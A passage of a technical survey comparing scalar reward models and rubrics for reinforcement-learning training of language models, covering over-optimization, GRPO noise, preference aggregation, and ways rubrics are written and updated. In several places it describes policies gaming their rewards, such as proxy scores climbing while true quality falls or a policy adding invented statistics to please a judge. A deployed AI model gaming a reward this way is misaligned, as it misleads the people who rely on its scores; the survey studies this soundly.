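Mistakes about the worst half barely lower the true reward, because at $\beta = 0.1$ the trained policy already draws more than 99% of its answers from the half that the proxy scores highest. Mistakes about the best half lower it much more, especially under harder training. The expected true reward starts at 0.5, climbs to about 0.63 near $\beta = 0.2$, and then falls back towards 0.5 while the proxy score keeps rising, which is the simplest form of reward over-optimization. By contrast, a proxy that gets only the best tenth right is a poor guide under mild training but nearly perfect under hard training.

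Chen and colleagues' survey of rubrics overstates the theorem when it cites it as proof that scalar reward models can't reliably tell excellent answers from good ones. The theorem takes the proxy's mistakes as given and derives their effects. It has no premise about neural networks, comparisons or criteria, so it applies equally to a reward model and to a rubric that misorders the best answers. Elsewhere, the survey applies the same result to rubrics and concludes that yes/no criteria lose resolution between good and excellent answers. It also argues against scalar rewards using a theorem by Gupta and colleagues, which shows that for any finite, fixed set of criteria, there is some true reward with which the resulting score has no correlation. But a finite, fixed set of criteria is a rubric, so this theorem seems to count against rubrics instead.

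Whether reward models or rubrics make more mistakes at the top of the quality range is therefore an empirical question. Zhang and colleagues give a plausible reason to worry about reward models. Excellent answers are rare among the policy's own samples, so a developer who wants to train on comparisons between them has to use answers from stronger models. The reward model may then learn superficial features of those answers instead of what makes them good. When the researchers added 5,000 such answers to the training data of a Bradley–Terry model, it became no better at guiding the policy. They acknowledge that other groups have trained successful reward models this way with up to 20 million samples.

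Their measurements show that rubrics also do poorly at telling strong answers apart. They had GPT-4.1 write a rubric from each prompt alone, then checked how often the answer with the higher rubric total was the one a GPT-4.1 judge preferred. The two matched on 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model, Qwen3-8B-Base, but on only 40.3% of pairs from the stronger Qwen3-8B. The figure for Qwen3-8B is below 50% because they counted every tie as a mistake, and two good answers can easily meet the same criteria. Rewriting the rubrics to separate strong answers raised that figure to between 46% and 49%.

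The theorem fits rubrics least well when answers tie, because it assumes a proxy that only reorders answers and so never gives two different ones the same score. Suppose a rubric recognizes the best half of the answers but gives them all full marks. Hard training would then leave the policy choosing among them at random, with an expected true reward of 0.75. That is higher than the 0.51 from a proxy that reverses the order of the best half, but further training wouldn't improve it. The theorem also assumes that the proxy score depends only on true quality, so it doesn't cover another common kind of mistake, where a reward model prefers the longer of two equally good answers.

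### Among answers that resemble each other

The theorem describes the end point of ideal training. In practice, GRPO learns from small groups of answers, and a judge can fail to tell those answers apart even if it would correctly rank answers across the whole range of quality. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this failure discriminative collapse in *ArenaRL*. They train agents, language models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as map search, on travel planning and research reports. As an agent improves, its attempts at a task become more alike and the judge's scores bunch together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9. The judge is also noisy, giving the same attempt somewhat different scores when it is scored again.

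GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four Lisbon plans are equally good and deserve 0.85 each, but noise in the judge's scoring produces 0.87, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.83. The standard deviation is 0.014, so the advantages are +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The curator's four answers received the same advantages, although their rewards ranged from 0.8 down to 0.2. The division therefore gives a group that differs only by noise as much influence on the policy as a group with real differences. It doesn't change the ratio of signal to noise within a group, because it scales both equally.

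*ArenaRL*, a paper from Alibaba, repeatedly scored the attempts at one example task and found that the noise in the scores was comparable to their spread within the group. The spread in a single round of scoring includes noise, so if the two were equal, noise would account for all of it. If noise instead made up half the variance, and both noise and true quality were normally distributed, the higher-scoring of two attempts would be the better one about 75% of the time. One task is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it can happen whenever a noisy judge scores similar answers.

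Their remedy is to rank the attempts against each other:

1. The agent makes one attempt by always choosing its most probable next token, and the judge compares every other attempt in the group with this one.
2. The results seed a knockout tournament, so that strong attempts don't eliminate each other early.
3. In each match the judge sees both attempts, in both orders, and the higher total wins.
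4. The final ranks become evenly spaced rewards from 1 down to 0, from which GRPO computes advantages as usual.

For a group of $N$ attempts, this takes $2N-2$ match-ups instead of the $N(N-1)/2$ needed to compare all pairs. In travel planning, an agent trained this way with groups of eight won 32.5% of comparisons with reference solutions, nearly the same as the 32.9% after training on all pairs.

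The full comparison below uses larger groups of 16 for travel and writing. All rows start from the same fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base, and GSPO is a method related to GRPO.

| Training | Travel planning, wins | Research reports, wins | Research reports completed | Writing, average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 16.4% | 16.7% | 32% | 72.2 |
| GRPO, separate scores | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% | 73.6 |
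| GSPO, separate scores | 17.2% | 25.2% | 21% | 73.0 |
| Tournament ranks | 41.8% | 64.3% | 99% | 80.3 |

Training on the separate scores didn't measurably improve the agent's travel planning. The judge that gave those scores used the same rubric as the tournament judge, so a rubric evidently doesn't prevent the stagnation. Chen and colleagues report that top candidates' scores were compressed in the same way in another study of rubric scoring.

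Noise may not explain the whole gap. The tournament judge also read the agents' reasoning and tool calls, while the judge that scored each attempt on its own saw only the final answers. The win rates for research reports count only completed reports, and GRPO completed 17. Qwen3-Max, the judge used in training, was also one of the two judges in the travel and research tests, though the test verdicts agreed with human verdicts 73.9% of the time.

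Ranking also has a weakness. Four attempts always receive 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, even if they are equally good, so the update is never small. Ranks help only if the judge orders attempts more accurately when it compares them side by side, and the results suggest that it does. Even with groups of two, where the update uses only which attempt won, the tournament-trained agent reached 20.8% in travel planning.

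When every answer in a group gets the same score, GRPO has no differences to learn from, so the group contributes nothing to training. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied such ties in mathematics, where a program marks each answer right or wrong. They trained only on problems that the starting model had solved in all eight attempts. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks.

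| Training on already-solved problems | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| GRPO plus a scalar reward model's score | 29.6 | 40.2 |
| GRPO with three imaginary failures added to each group | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| GRPO with two deliberately wrong solutions in each group | 31.5 | 41.2 |

Using a scalar reward model as the tie-breaker helped a little with both models. The imaginary failures gave every correct answer a positive advantage without adding any information, and with the larger model they did worse than plain GRPO. Real wrong solutions worked best. These tasks have right answers, so the same numbers shouldn't be expected for open-ended writing, but GRPO has the same problem when a rubric gives every answer full marks.

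### Between different kinds of fault

An overall score has to weigh very different kinds of faults against each other, so a reader can't tell from it whether the scorer noticed a particular fault. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* includes three pairs of scored answers that show this. The requests were to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish, write a sentence with the word "dense", and explain how dyspraxia, a coordination disorder, affects command at a fire. The table lists, in order, the score from Skywork (the trained reward model), the holistic judge's rating, and the two components of the checklist score.

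| Answer | Skywork | Holistic judge | Checklist: program | Checklist: grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct Spanish translation | 25.5 | 100 | 100 | 95.2 |
| Garbled mix of several languages | 0.0 | 100 | 100 | 0.0 |
| "Dense" forest with trees close together | 33.1 | 100 | 100 | 97.3 |
| "Dense" vegetation on a forest floor | 8.0 | 100 | 100 | 96.6 |
| Coherent account of dyspraxia | 77.2 | 100 | none | 83.6 |
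| Account that breaks off into Chinese | 0.0 | 0.0 | none | 13.6 |

The holistic judge gave the garbled translation full marks. That rating is the average of 25 samples, so it wasn't the result of one unlucky draw. The same language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, gave the text zero when it served as the checklist grader. The main difference was that the checklist grader had to judge whether the text was in Spanish and whether it translated the sentence accurately and completely, instead of rating the answer as a whole. This small example directly illustrates the claim that narrow questions are easier to answer correctly.

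Skywork scored the correct translation well above the garbled one, as it should. Its scores for the two sentences with "dense" are more questionable. Both use the word correctly, yet their scores differ by 25.1 points, almost the same gap as between the two translations. Under the Bradley–Terry model, equal gaps mean equal confidence in the preference. Preferring the first sentence is defensible, since it shows what "dense" means, while the second piles up near-synonyms ("thick, lush"). It is much harder to defend being as sure of that preference as of the difference between Spanish and gibberish. The gap also matters in training. The Apple researchers selected pairs by it, so both pairs would be about equally likely to enter the training data. The checklist grader scored the two "dense" sentences 0.7 points apart.

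The checklist also misses an error in the table. Its program passed the garbled translation, probably because a few Spanish words at the start of a text are enough to pass a simple test for Spanish. The final score averages the two components, so a lenient program raises a bad answer's score. Holistic judges can detect garbling too, as this one did when it gave the broken answer in the dyspraxia pair a zero. Three pairs that the researchers chose as illustrations can't establish how often any of these scorers fails.

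### Between people who want different things

The arguments so far rest on the assumption that every answer has one true quality. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, examine what happens when that assumption is false. They use the term hidden context for anything that influences a comparison but is missing from the reward model's input, most obviously who made the comparison, but also the instructions that person was following and inconsistency in their judgments.

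Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. The company asks users whether they prefer answers that include information about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. Suppose 20% of users have low incomes and would gain 10 units of benefit from the information, while the other 80% would lose 1 unit because it distracts them. Including it would produce an average gain of $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$ units per user. But the comparisons record which answer each user prefers, not how strongly, and 80% prefer the answer without the grant. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these comparisons scores the answer with the grant 1.39 points lower, so the policy learns to leave it out.

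With more than two answers, the result is subtler than majority rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores put the answers in the same order as their Borda counts, a measure from voting theory:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers and $p(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons in which people choose $a$ over $b$. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

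Suppose five labelers compare a short, a medium and a long answer to the same question. Three like the short answer best and the long one least. The other two like the medium answer best, then the long one, then the short one. The short answer wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. The medium answer wins 40% against the short one and 100% against the long one, for an average of 70%. So the reward model scores the medium answer highest, although most labelers prefer the short one. If the long answer had not been in the data, the short one would have scored highest.

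That outcome isn't obviously bad, since nobody ranks the medium answer last. The three labelers in the majority might disagree, and they could make the short answer win by falsely ranking the medium answer last, which would lower its average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive to misreport. They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because people with strong and weak preferences give the same label. They don't consider the average benefit ideal, though, and warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

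A single score can't represent group preferences that form a cycle. For example, three equal groups of travelers might be choosing among three plans for Lisbon. The first group ranks them cheap, step-free, scenic. The second ranks them step-free, scenic, cheap, and the third scenic, cheap, step-free. Two thirds of the travelers then prefer the cheap plan to the step-free one, two thirds prefer the step-free plan to the scenic one, and two thirds prefer the scenic plan to the cheap one. Whichever plan scores highest, two thirds of the travelers prefer a specific alternative. A Bradley–Terry model would give all three plans the same score, just as it would if the travelers had no preference.

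Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, assuming no exact ties, a score can agree with the majority on every pair of answers if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. They write about reward models, but their definition covers any rule that assigns one number to each answer, so the result also holds for rubric totals. For three answers, they find that about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings produce a cycle. As the number of answers grows, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast.

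This last result is only a limited objection to a single score. It assumes that people draw their rankings independently and at random, with limits on how much more popular one answer can be than another, but real answers to a request often include some that nearly everyone dislikes. A single cycle among thousands of answers prevents a score from matching the majority on every pair, but the score could still match it on almost all of them.

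The Bradley–Terry model requires that preferences contain no cycles and that their strengths, measured in log odds, add up. If 73% prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, then 88% must prefer A to C. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) turns this into an exact test, in which the log odds must sum to zero around every loop of answers. Developers fit the model whether or not the data pass, and the fitted scores can then reverse the ranking that careful labelers would give. Passing the test doesn't prove that the labels are good, because labels with a consistent bias towards familiar formats also pass, and the reward model learns that bias.

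One alternative is to give up the single score. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) represents each answer as a list of learned numbers and compares two answers using their lists, which allows A to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this model in GRPO-style training and computes a separate advantage for each of its dimensions. Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, instead trains a policy to write answers that people prefer to those of a rival policy. Liu and colleagues prove that the ideal result of this training is a mixture of answers whenever no single answer beats all others. For the three groups of travelers, the policy would produce each plan a third of the time. It would still produce plans that minorities prefer, but each traveler would get a random plan rather than the one that suits them.

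Another approach still scores answers but predicts a distribution of scores for each one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, where labelers judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They gave each reward model pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into harmful replies, and counted how often the model scored the harmful answer above the safe one. They also measured how often each model agreed with people about helpfulness on ordinary requests.

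| Reward model | Training data | Prefers harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, pessimistic score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The pessimistic score is the 1st percentile of an answer's distribution. It penalizes answers that please one set of labelers and alarm the other. Using it roughly halves the ordinary model's rate of harmful preferences but lowers accuracy by two points. The distribution's average did worse than the ordinary model on both measures. The experiment tested only the reward model and didn't train a policy. The 1st percentile is also still a single number. The distribution helps a developer make a better-informed choice of number, but somebody still has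 to decide how much one group's objection should count.

Learning the distribution is also hard. If people split evenly between two answers, the comparisons look the same whether everyone is indifferent or two camps disagree strongly. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise comparisons can't identify different types of labelers and that doing so requires rankings of at least three answers. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that comparisons also can't pin down the averages and spreads of bell-shaped score distributions. For instance, doubling every average and spread changes no predicted preference. To fix this, the paper adds two coarse quality labels as fixed points. A bell curve also has only one peak, but human ratings often form clusters or opposing camps, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026). Its model can predict several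 peaks, and does so more often for answers on which people disagree more.

Developers can also train a separate reward model for each group of people. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that this usually requires stable groups, which real users may not form. Even with good group models, a chatbot that can't tell its users apart has to follow one policy for all of them. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), under certain conditions the best single policy is the one with the highest average reward across user types, but finding it may require information that developers often lack, such as who made each comparison.

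Rubric weights also average over people. Suppose the admissions chatbot's developer is considering the criterion "mentions the Pell Grant". If the developer asks users how much this information matters to them and averages the replies, the criterion gets a positive weight. If users instead vote on whether to include it, it drops out, as it did with the reward model. Unlike a set of comparisons, a rubric can record how much something matters, provided that people report it honestly and on a common scale. But once the weights are fixed, two students who type the same question get the same ranking of answers, whatever their families earn. Changing the criterion to "mentions the Pell Grant if the student's family has a low income" helps only when the student has stated this, and a reward model also takes that part of the request as input.

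## How are rubrics written, and which ones separate good answers?

A rubric can separate two answers only if they differ on at least one of its criteria. Whether it includes such a criterion depends largely on what its writer could see: the request alone, a reference answer, some flawed attempts, or two answers with the better one labeled.

### From the request alone

The simplest method is to show a language model the request and ask it for criteria. Zhang and colleagues, whose theorem concerns mistakes among the best answers, had GPT-4.1 write yes/no criteria with weights from 1 to 3. Their prompt is almost a manual for rubric writers:

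- Cover everything a perfect answer would contain, including its supporting reasons.
- Test one thing per criterion.
- Don't penalize the same mistake twice.
- Put the necessary facts into the criterion, so that the grader checks for "Ottawa" and not just for "the capital of Canada".
- Aim for a rubric on which the model fails about half the items.

The last rule makes sense because a criterion that 99% of answers meet gives only 0.08 bits of information, while one that half of them meet gives a full bit. But a writer who sees only the request has to guess what the answers will get wrong. The rule about facts also has a drawback. If the writer believes that Toronto is the capital of Canada and puts that in the rubric, the grader will mark down every correct answer.

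### From an expert or a reference answer

Experts can supply facts that the model lacks. For *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, people wrote an average of 10.4 criteria for each everyday request and 18.0 for each science or mathematics problem. On seven of nine measures, training with these rubrics as rewards gave better results than training with rubrics that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote for the same requests.

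A reference answer brings some of that knowledge into a rubric with less human work. In the main method of Gunjal and colleagues, the rubric writer works from a reference answer. The rubric could then include the broken lift in Lisbon, but it could also include incidental details of the reference answer. If the reference plan includes the tile museum and the writer makes that visit essential, an equally good plan with a different museum loses points.

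### From the faults of sample answers

Another way to find useful criteria is to look at how answers actually fail. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* describes a "candidate-based" method:

1. Four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, answer the instruction, which gives a range from poor to decent.
2. A 72-billion-parameter model reads the instruction and the answers and writes a checklist of all the ways they could fail.
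3. The same model gives each item a weight from 0 to 100.

The researchers compared these checklists with "direct" ones, which the large model wrote from the instruction alone. They rated 50 pairs of checklists by hand, and GPT-4o rated 500.

| Quality of the checklist | By hand: direct | By hand: candidate-based | GPT-4o: direct | GPT-4o: candidate-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall | 38.0% | 56.0% | 40.6% | 51.2% |
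| Follows naturally from the instruction | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 85.1 |
| Objective | 88.5 | 91.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 |
| Comprehensive | 74.0 | 82.0 | 69.2 | 64.8 |
| One thing per item | 68.0 | 90.0 | 98.6 | 99.0 |

The candidate-based checklists won overall in both comparisons and also worked better in training. The hand comparison is weak evidence by itself, since its 56% to 38% result represents only 28 wins to 19. The two comparisons also gave different results for comprehensiveness, where one would expect sample answers to help most. A checklist built around the failures of four small models may leave out requirements that all four met.

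### From a preferred and a rejected answer

A list of faults doesn't show which of them matter to people. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from answers that already have preference labels. A language model reads the request, the answers and the labels, and writes the two kinds of criteria found in the curator's rubric: hard rules taken from the request, and principles that might explain the preference. The same model then judges the answers using the rubric, and the researchers keep the rubric only if the judgments agree with the labels often enough. For a single pair, this means choosing the preferred answer. Because new requests come without labels, the researchers also train a smaller model to write similar rubrics from the request alone.

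One example request is for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Two judge models chose the longer answer for its detail, although it broke the limit. A third judge, which used a rubric, checked the limit first and chose the shorter answer.

Rubrics made this way inherit flaws in the labels. For its science and medical requests, *OpenRubrics* took the labels from two scalar reward models, which ranked answers from four language models. A bias in those reward models could reappear in the rubrics as what looks like a legitimate principle.

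In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that rubrics from *OpenRubrics* also contain a lot of padding. Most have at least seven items, but randomly deleting a few from the training data changed the accuracy of the judge trained on it by at most 0.42 percentage points. Their own method assesses the two answers being compared before writing a rubric. A model picks the aspects relevant to each answer, such as logic or safety, and assesses them, quoting the request and the answer as evidence. A second prompt then turns the differences between the two assessments into a short rubric.

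Averaged over three benchmarks, a judge based on Qwen3-8B picked the preferred answer 76.4% of the time without a rubric, 79.0% with rubrics from a writer trained without the evidence step, and 85.8% with the full method. Accuracy was nearly as high when the rubric writer was trained on 1,000 examples (85.6%) as on 12,000 (86.0%).

The rubric writer in *CDRRM* reads both answers before it writes, so it can judge which is better and choose criteria to match. This complicates the comparison with no rubric. In one of the paper's examples, the user requests an executive summary, and one answer is short while the other is long and breaks off mid-sentence. The rubric forbids breaking off mid-sentence, a criterion few people would think of without seeing the long answer. It also forbids headings and bullet points that the user didn't request, which could penalize a good summary. Rubrics tailored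 to a pair also don't transfer easily to GRPO, where one rubric has to rank a whole group of answers.

The 76.4% also suggests that the agreement filter, which both methods use, is lenient, because a judge that usually picks the preferred answer without a rubric will let many useless rubrics through.

### Training the rubric writer

In these methods, the writer learns by imitating rubrics that passed the filter. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, instead reward the writer for rubrics that help a judge. After a round of imitation, they alternate between two kinds of training:

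1. They freeze the writer, have it produce one rubric per request, and train the judge to pick the preferred answer with that rubric. The judge also earns a reward for discussing every criterion.
2. They freeze the judge and train the writer with GRPO. A rubric earns 1 if the judge picks the preferred answer after reading it, and 0 otherwise.

The judge is trained first because, early in training, the rubric writer produces very different rubrics, which makes its training signal noisy. Xu and colleagues prove, under an assumption about the relative size of the updates, that the writer's updates vary more than the judge's do when the rubrics are fixed.

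Their writer sees only the request, so it can't tailor its criteria to the winning answer as the *CDRRM* writer can. The writer's reward doesn't test whether a criterion is right. If labelers tend to prefer long answers, "gives extensive detail" will earn rewards even on requests where a brief answer would be better. On a set of preference benchmarks, the trained writer and judge averaged 74.8%, compared with 70.1% for the imitation-trained pair from *OpenRubrics* and 58.9% for an untrained Qwen3-8B in both roles. These averages measure the writer and judge together, not separately.

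### Separating two strong answers

Even a sensible rubric may not distinguish answers that are both good. Zhang and colleagues refine their prompt-only rubrics for this purpose:

1. Collect answers to the request from strong models and score them with the current rubric.
2. Take the two highest-scoring answers.
3. Show GPT-4.1 the request, the rubric and both answers, and ask it to add, rewrite, split or delete criteria so that the rubric separates strong answers better.
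4. Score the answers again with the new rubric and repeat.

The procedure always picks the answers with the highest current scores, which are the ones the rubric is most likely to no longer distinguish. Unlike the rubric writers in *OpenRubrics*, GPT-4.1 gets no label for the better answer, so it has to judge which differences are improvements.

Their medical example concerns a young girl with repeated pain at the inner corner of her eye and a long history of using decongestants. She now has severe chills, double vision when she looks sideways, and a congested optic disc. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly name the likely diagnosis, cavernous sinus thrombosis, which is a blood clot in a large vein behind the eyes. The first rubric has nine criteria. Both answers meet all of them except a medical disclaimer, so they tie at 18 out of 20. The refinement makes these changes to the scores:

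| Step | Available points | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rubric | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| New: urgent imaging needed to confirm the diagnosis | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| New: other cranial nerves may be affected | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| New: avoids an incorrect main diagnosis | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Antibiotics criterion rises from weight 1 to 2 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Refined rubric | 27 | 25 | 22 |

The rewards go from 0.90 each to 0.93 and 0.81, so GRPO would now have a difference to learn from. The imaging criterion improves the rubric, since a doctor would want the scan, but the criterion about incorrect diagnoses does not, because it largely repeats the first item and breaks the rule against double counting.

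The refined rubric may not have put the right answer first. Answer 1 received 1 point for mentioning the other nerves and 3 for linking the eye pain and the decongestants to an earlier infection, but the paper's text of the answer, which may be abridged, does neither. Without those four points, it would score 21 and lose to answer 2, which explains in some detail how the infection spread. A more detailed rubric gives the grader more chances to make a mistake that changes the ranking.

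Refinement also raised the rubrics' agreement with GPT-4.1's preferences across 1,000 prompts. As before, the strong answers come from Qwen3-8B, the weak ones from Qwen3-8B-Base, and ties count as errors.

| Rubric | Strong answers | Weak answers |
|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined with one pair from a weaker model | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined with one pair from a strong model | 45.8% | 66.7% |
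| Refined with four pairs from a strong model | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Refined with four pairs from 16 varied strong models | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Refining the rubrics with four pairs added eight or nine points among strong answers but only about three among weak ones. Strong examples also helped more than weaker ones in telling strong answers apart. The gap between the last two rows is small enough to be due to chance, although policies trained on the varied version did slightly better.

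Even the best of these rubrics is about 20 points less accurate among strong answers than among weak ones. The figures don't show how much of that gap comes from ties. If a rubric were right about 70% of the strong pairs it separated, an accuracy of 40.3% would mean that 42% of the pairs tied, and 49.2% would mean that 30% did. In that case, refinement would mainly break ties. The measurement is also somewhat circular, because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and supplied the "correct" preferences. The researchers used one model for both to keep disagreements between models out of the comparison, but agreement with doctors could well be lower.

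### Why a rubric wears out

A rubric that separates the policy's answers at the start of training may not do so later. Suppose the rubric has five criteria, the policy writes eight answers, and each answer independently meets each criterion with the same probability. The chance that all eight get full marks is that probability raised to the 40th power.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
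|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that all eight answers get full marks | almost 0 | 1.5% | 13% | 67% |

Training moves the policy from left to right in this table, closer to satisfying the rubric. As this happens, the rubric saturates, meaning that it less often gives the policy anything to learn from, even if the answers still differ in ways people would care about.

In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reproduced EvoLM, an earlier method in which one Qwen3-8B model alternates between 50 steps of learning to answer and 50 steps of learning to write rubrics. They then measured how often all eight rewards in a group were identical. On 100 fixed prompts, this happened in 32% of groups at step 200, 27% to 29% from steps 400 to 800, and 44% at step 1,000. The final increase is consistent with saturation, but it is based on one checkpoint and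 100 prompts. The share of rubrics in a valid format also fell from 95% to 82% between the last two checkpoints, which may have contributed to the increase.

Their own method, RACE, produced a much larger sample of 32,653 groups, and all the rewards were identical in 24.5% of them. In 95.5% of these tied groups, every answer scored 0.8 or above. Every answer scored 0.2 or below in only 2.2%, so ties rarely came from rubrics that no answer could satisfy.

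Chen, Jiang and colleagues conclude that the policy had come to meet all the criteria, but their data only partly support this. Scores were already high early on. Ties were about as common at step 50 (24.2%) as at step 700 (22.4%), and at both steps every answer scored at least 0.8 in about three quarters of the groups. The average spread within a group did shrink, from 0.073 to 0.064. The judge was also a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, which read the rubric and gave one overall rating. It may have given high ratings to answers that missed some criteria, and checking this would require a separate verdict on each criterion.

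Both runs kept training the rubric writer, so neither shows what happens when a rubric never changes. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) plots the scores that fixed scorers give and finds that they fall in a narrower range for later answers.

### Rewriting the rubric during training

One remedy is to keep adding criteria. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, the starting point is a human-written rubric, and every training step extends it:

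1. The current policy writes eight answers to a request, and a control model writes another eight. The control is either the original model or the policy from the previous step.
2. For each of eight pairs, o3-mini looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria.
3. It merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. The grader scores the policy's answers on the old and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

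Comparing two answers that both get full marks can reveal a criterion missing from the rubric. For example, a rubric for a question about how to test for carbon dioxide might only check that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. An answer that gives only this test would then score the same as one that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid, because the rubric has no criterion for relevance.

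The paper supports this with a bound. Let $g_U$ be the average update that the true reward would produce and $g_R$ the one that the rubric produces. If the true reward is a weighted sum of yes/no criteria, some of which the rubric lacks, then

$$\|g_U - g_R\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}\;\cdot\;\sum_{j\ \text{missing}} |w_j|.$$

The square root measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters $\theta$. The sum is the total weight of the missing criteria, so adding one of them with its proper weight lowers the upper bound on the error. The result doesn't support adding a criterion that isn't part of the true reward. Such a criterion adds its own error, and o3-mini has no label showing which criteria belong to the true reward.

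The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with several versions of the rubric. The first column below gives the average score on held-out requests, based only on the human-written criteria. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are benchmarks in which a judge compares the policy's answers with another model's.

| Rubric used in training | Held-out rubrics | AlpacaEval wins | AlpacaEval wins, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard wins |
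|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, fixed | 61.0 | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| Plus a universal requirement | 59.4 | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% |
| Plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| Plus criteria from pairs, original model as control | 62.7 | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
| Plus criteria from pairs, previous policy as control | 63.2 | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

The new criteria improved every measure in the table, but the gain of 8.6 points on AlpacaEval shrinks to 2.4 after adjusting for length, so much of it probably came from longer answers. On the held-out rubrics, criteria from single answers did about as well as criteria from pairs. The comparison also doesn't show how much it matters when the criteria are written. A fairer test of updating would give the fixed rubric the same number of extra criteria from pairs, all written before training began.

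RACE retrains the rubric writer instead of extending each rubric. When a group's scores are nearly tied, it checks whether the answers differ in wording and meaning. If they don't, it skips the group; otherwise, it attributes the near-tie to the rubric and saves the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Once saturated groups become common, training switches from the policy to the writer, which is rewarded for rubrics that widen the score gap between the saved answers. Training returns to the policy when the writer stops improving.

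Training the rubric writer on a saved order of answers can make its rubrics more specific. For a request to find the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, EvoLM's writer asked for "the correct maximum-area value", while the RACE writer specified 144 square units. The share of criteria with a concrete expected value rose from 10.1% to 18.0% during training. But the saved order comes from the old rubric and the same small judge, with no outside check. If they rank the worse answer first, the writer learns to make that mistake more confidently.

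Chen, Jiang and colleagues report that, after 500 policy updates, RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM's fixed update schedule and 71.0 for rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote once. Updating on a schedule gained only 0.3 points over the GPT-4.1 rubrics. RACE did better, but its average fell to 70.8 when the policy also trained on the groups RACE normally skips, so the choice of groups seems to matter at least as much as the new rubrics. Most of these benchmarks test mathematics, code, reasoning or factual knowledge, and the scores for the other methods come from earlier reports.

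Sometimes the criteria are sound but the scoring is flawed. For instance, if a policy learns to add invented statistics to its essays, adding "supports its claims" to a list that a judge rates as a whole may barely lower the score, whereas a fixed deduction for unsupported figures would. Li and colleagues therefore let a language-model agent revise the entire reward: the criteria, how each is scored, and the rule that combines them. Every five training steps, the agent reviews recent answers and their scores, looks for a likely fault, and proposes several changes. The system rescores those answers under each proposal. It adopts a proposal only if the change corrects the faulty scores, leaves sound ones alone, and keeps answers to the same request distinguishable.

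This method raised the policy's score from its starting point by 2.107 points in writing and 4.767 in role-play, and it outscored four other methods under all three test judges. One of those methods used a fixed general rubric, and another used fixed rubrics for each request. The comparison therefore favors updating rubrics, though the updates changed the scoring and combination rules as well as the criteria.

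## How should the criterion scores be combined?

A weighted sum lets an answer make up for a serious fault with small merits. Under the Lisbon rubric, a plan with stairs at several stops still earns 7 of 10 points if it meets the other three criteria. A step-free plan within budget earns only 6 if it leaves out the travel times and forgets the vegetarian, yet a wheelchair user could follow only this second plan. A heavier weight on step-free access would fix this case. To rule out such trades, though, the weight would have to exceed the sum of all the others, and only one criterion in a rubric can have such a weight.

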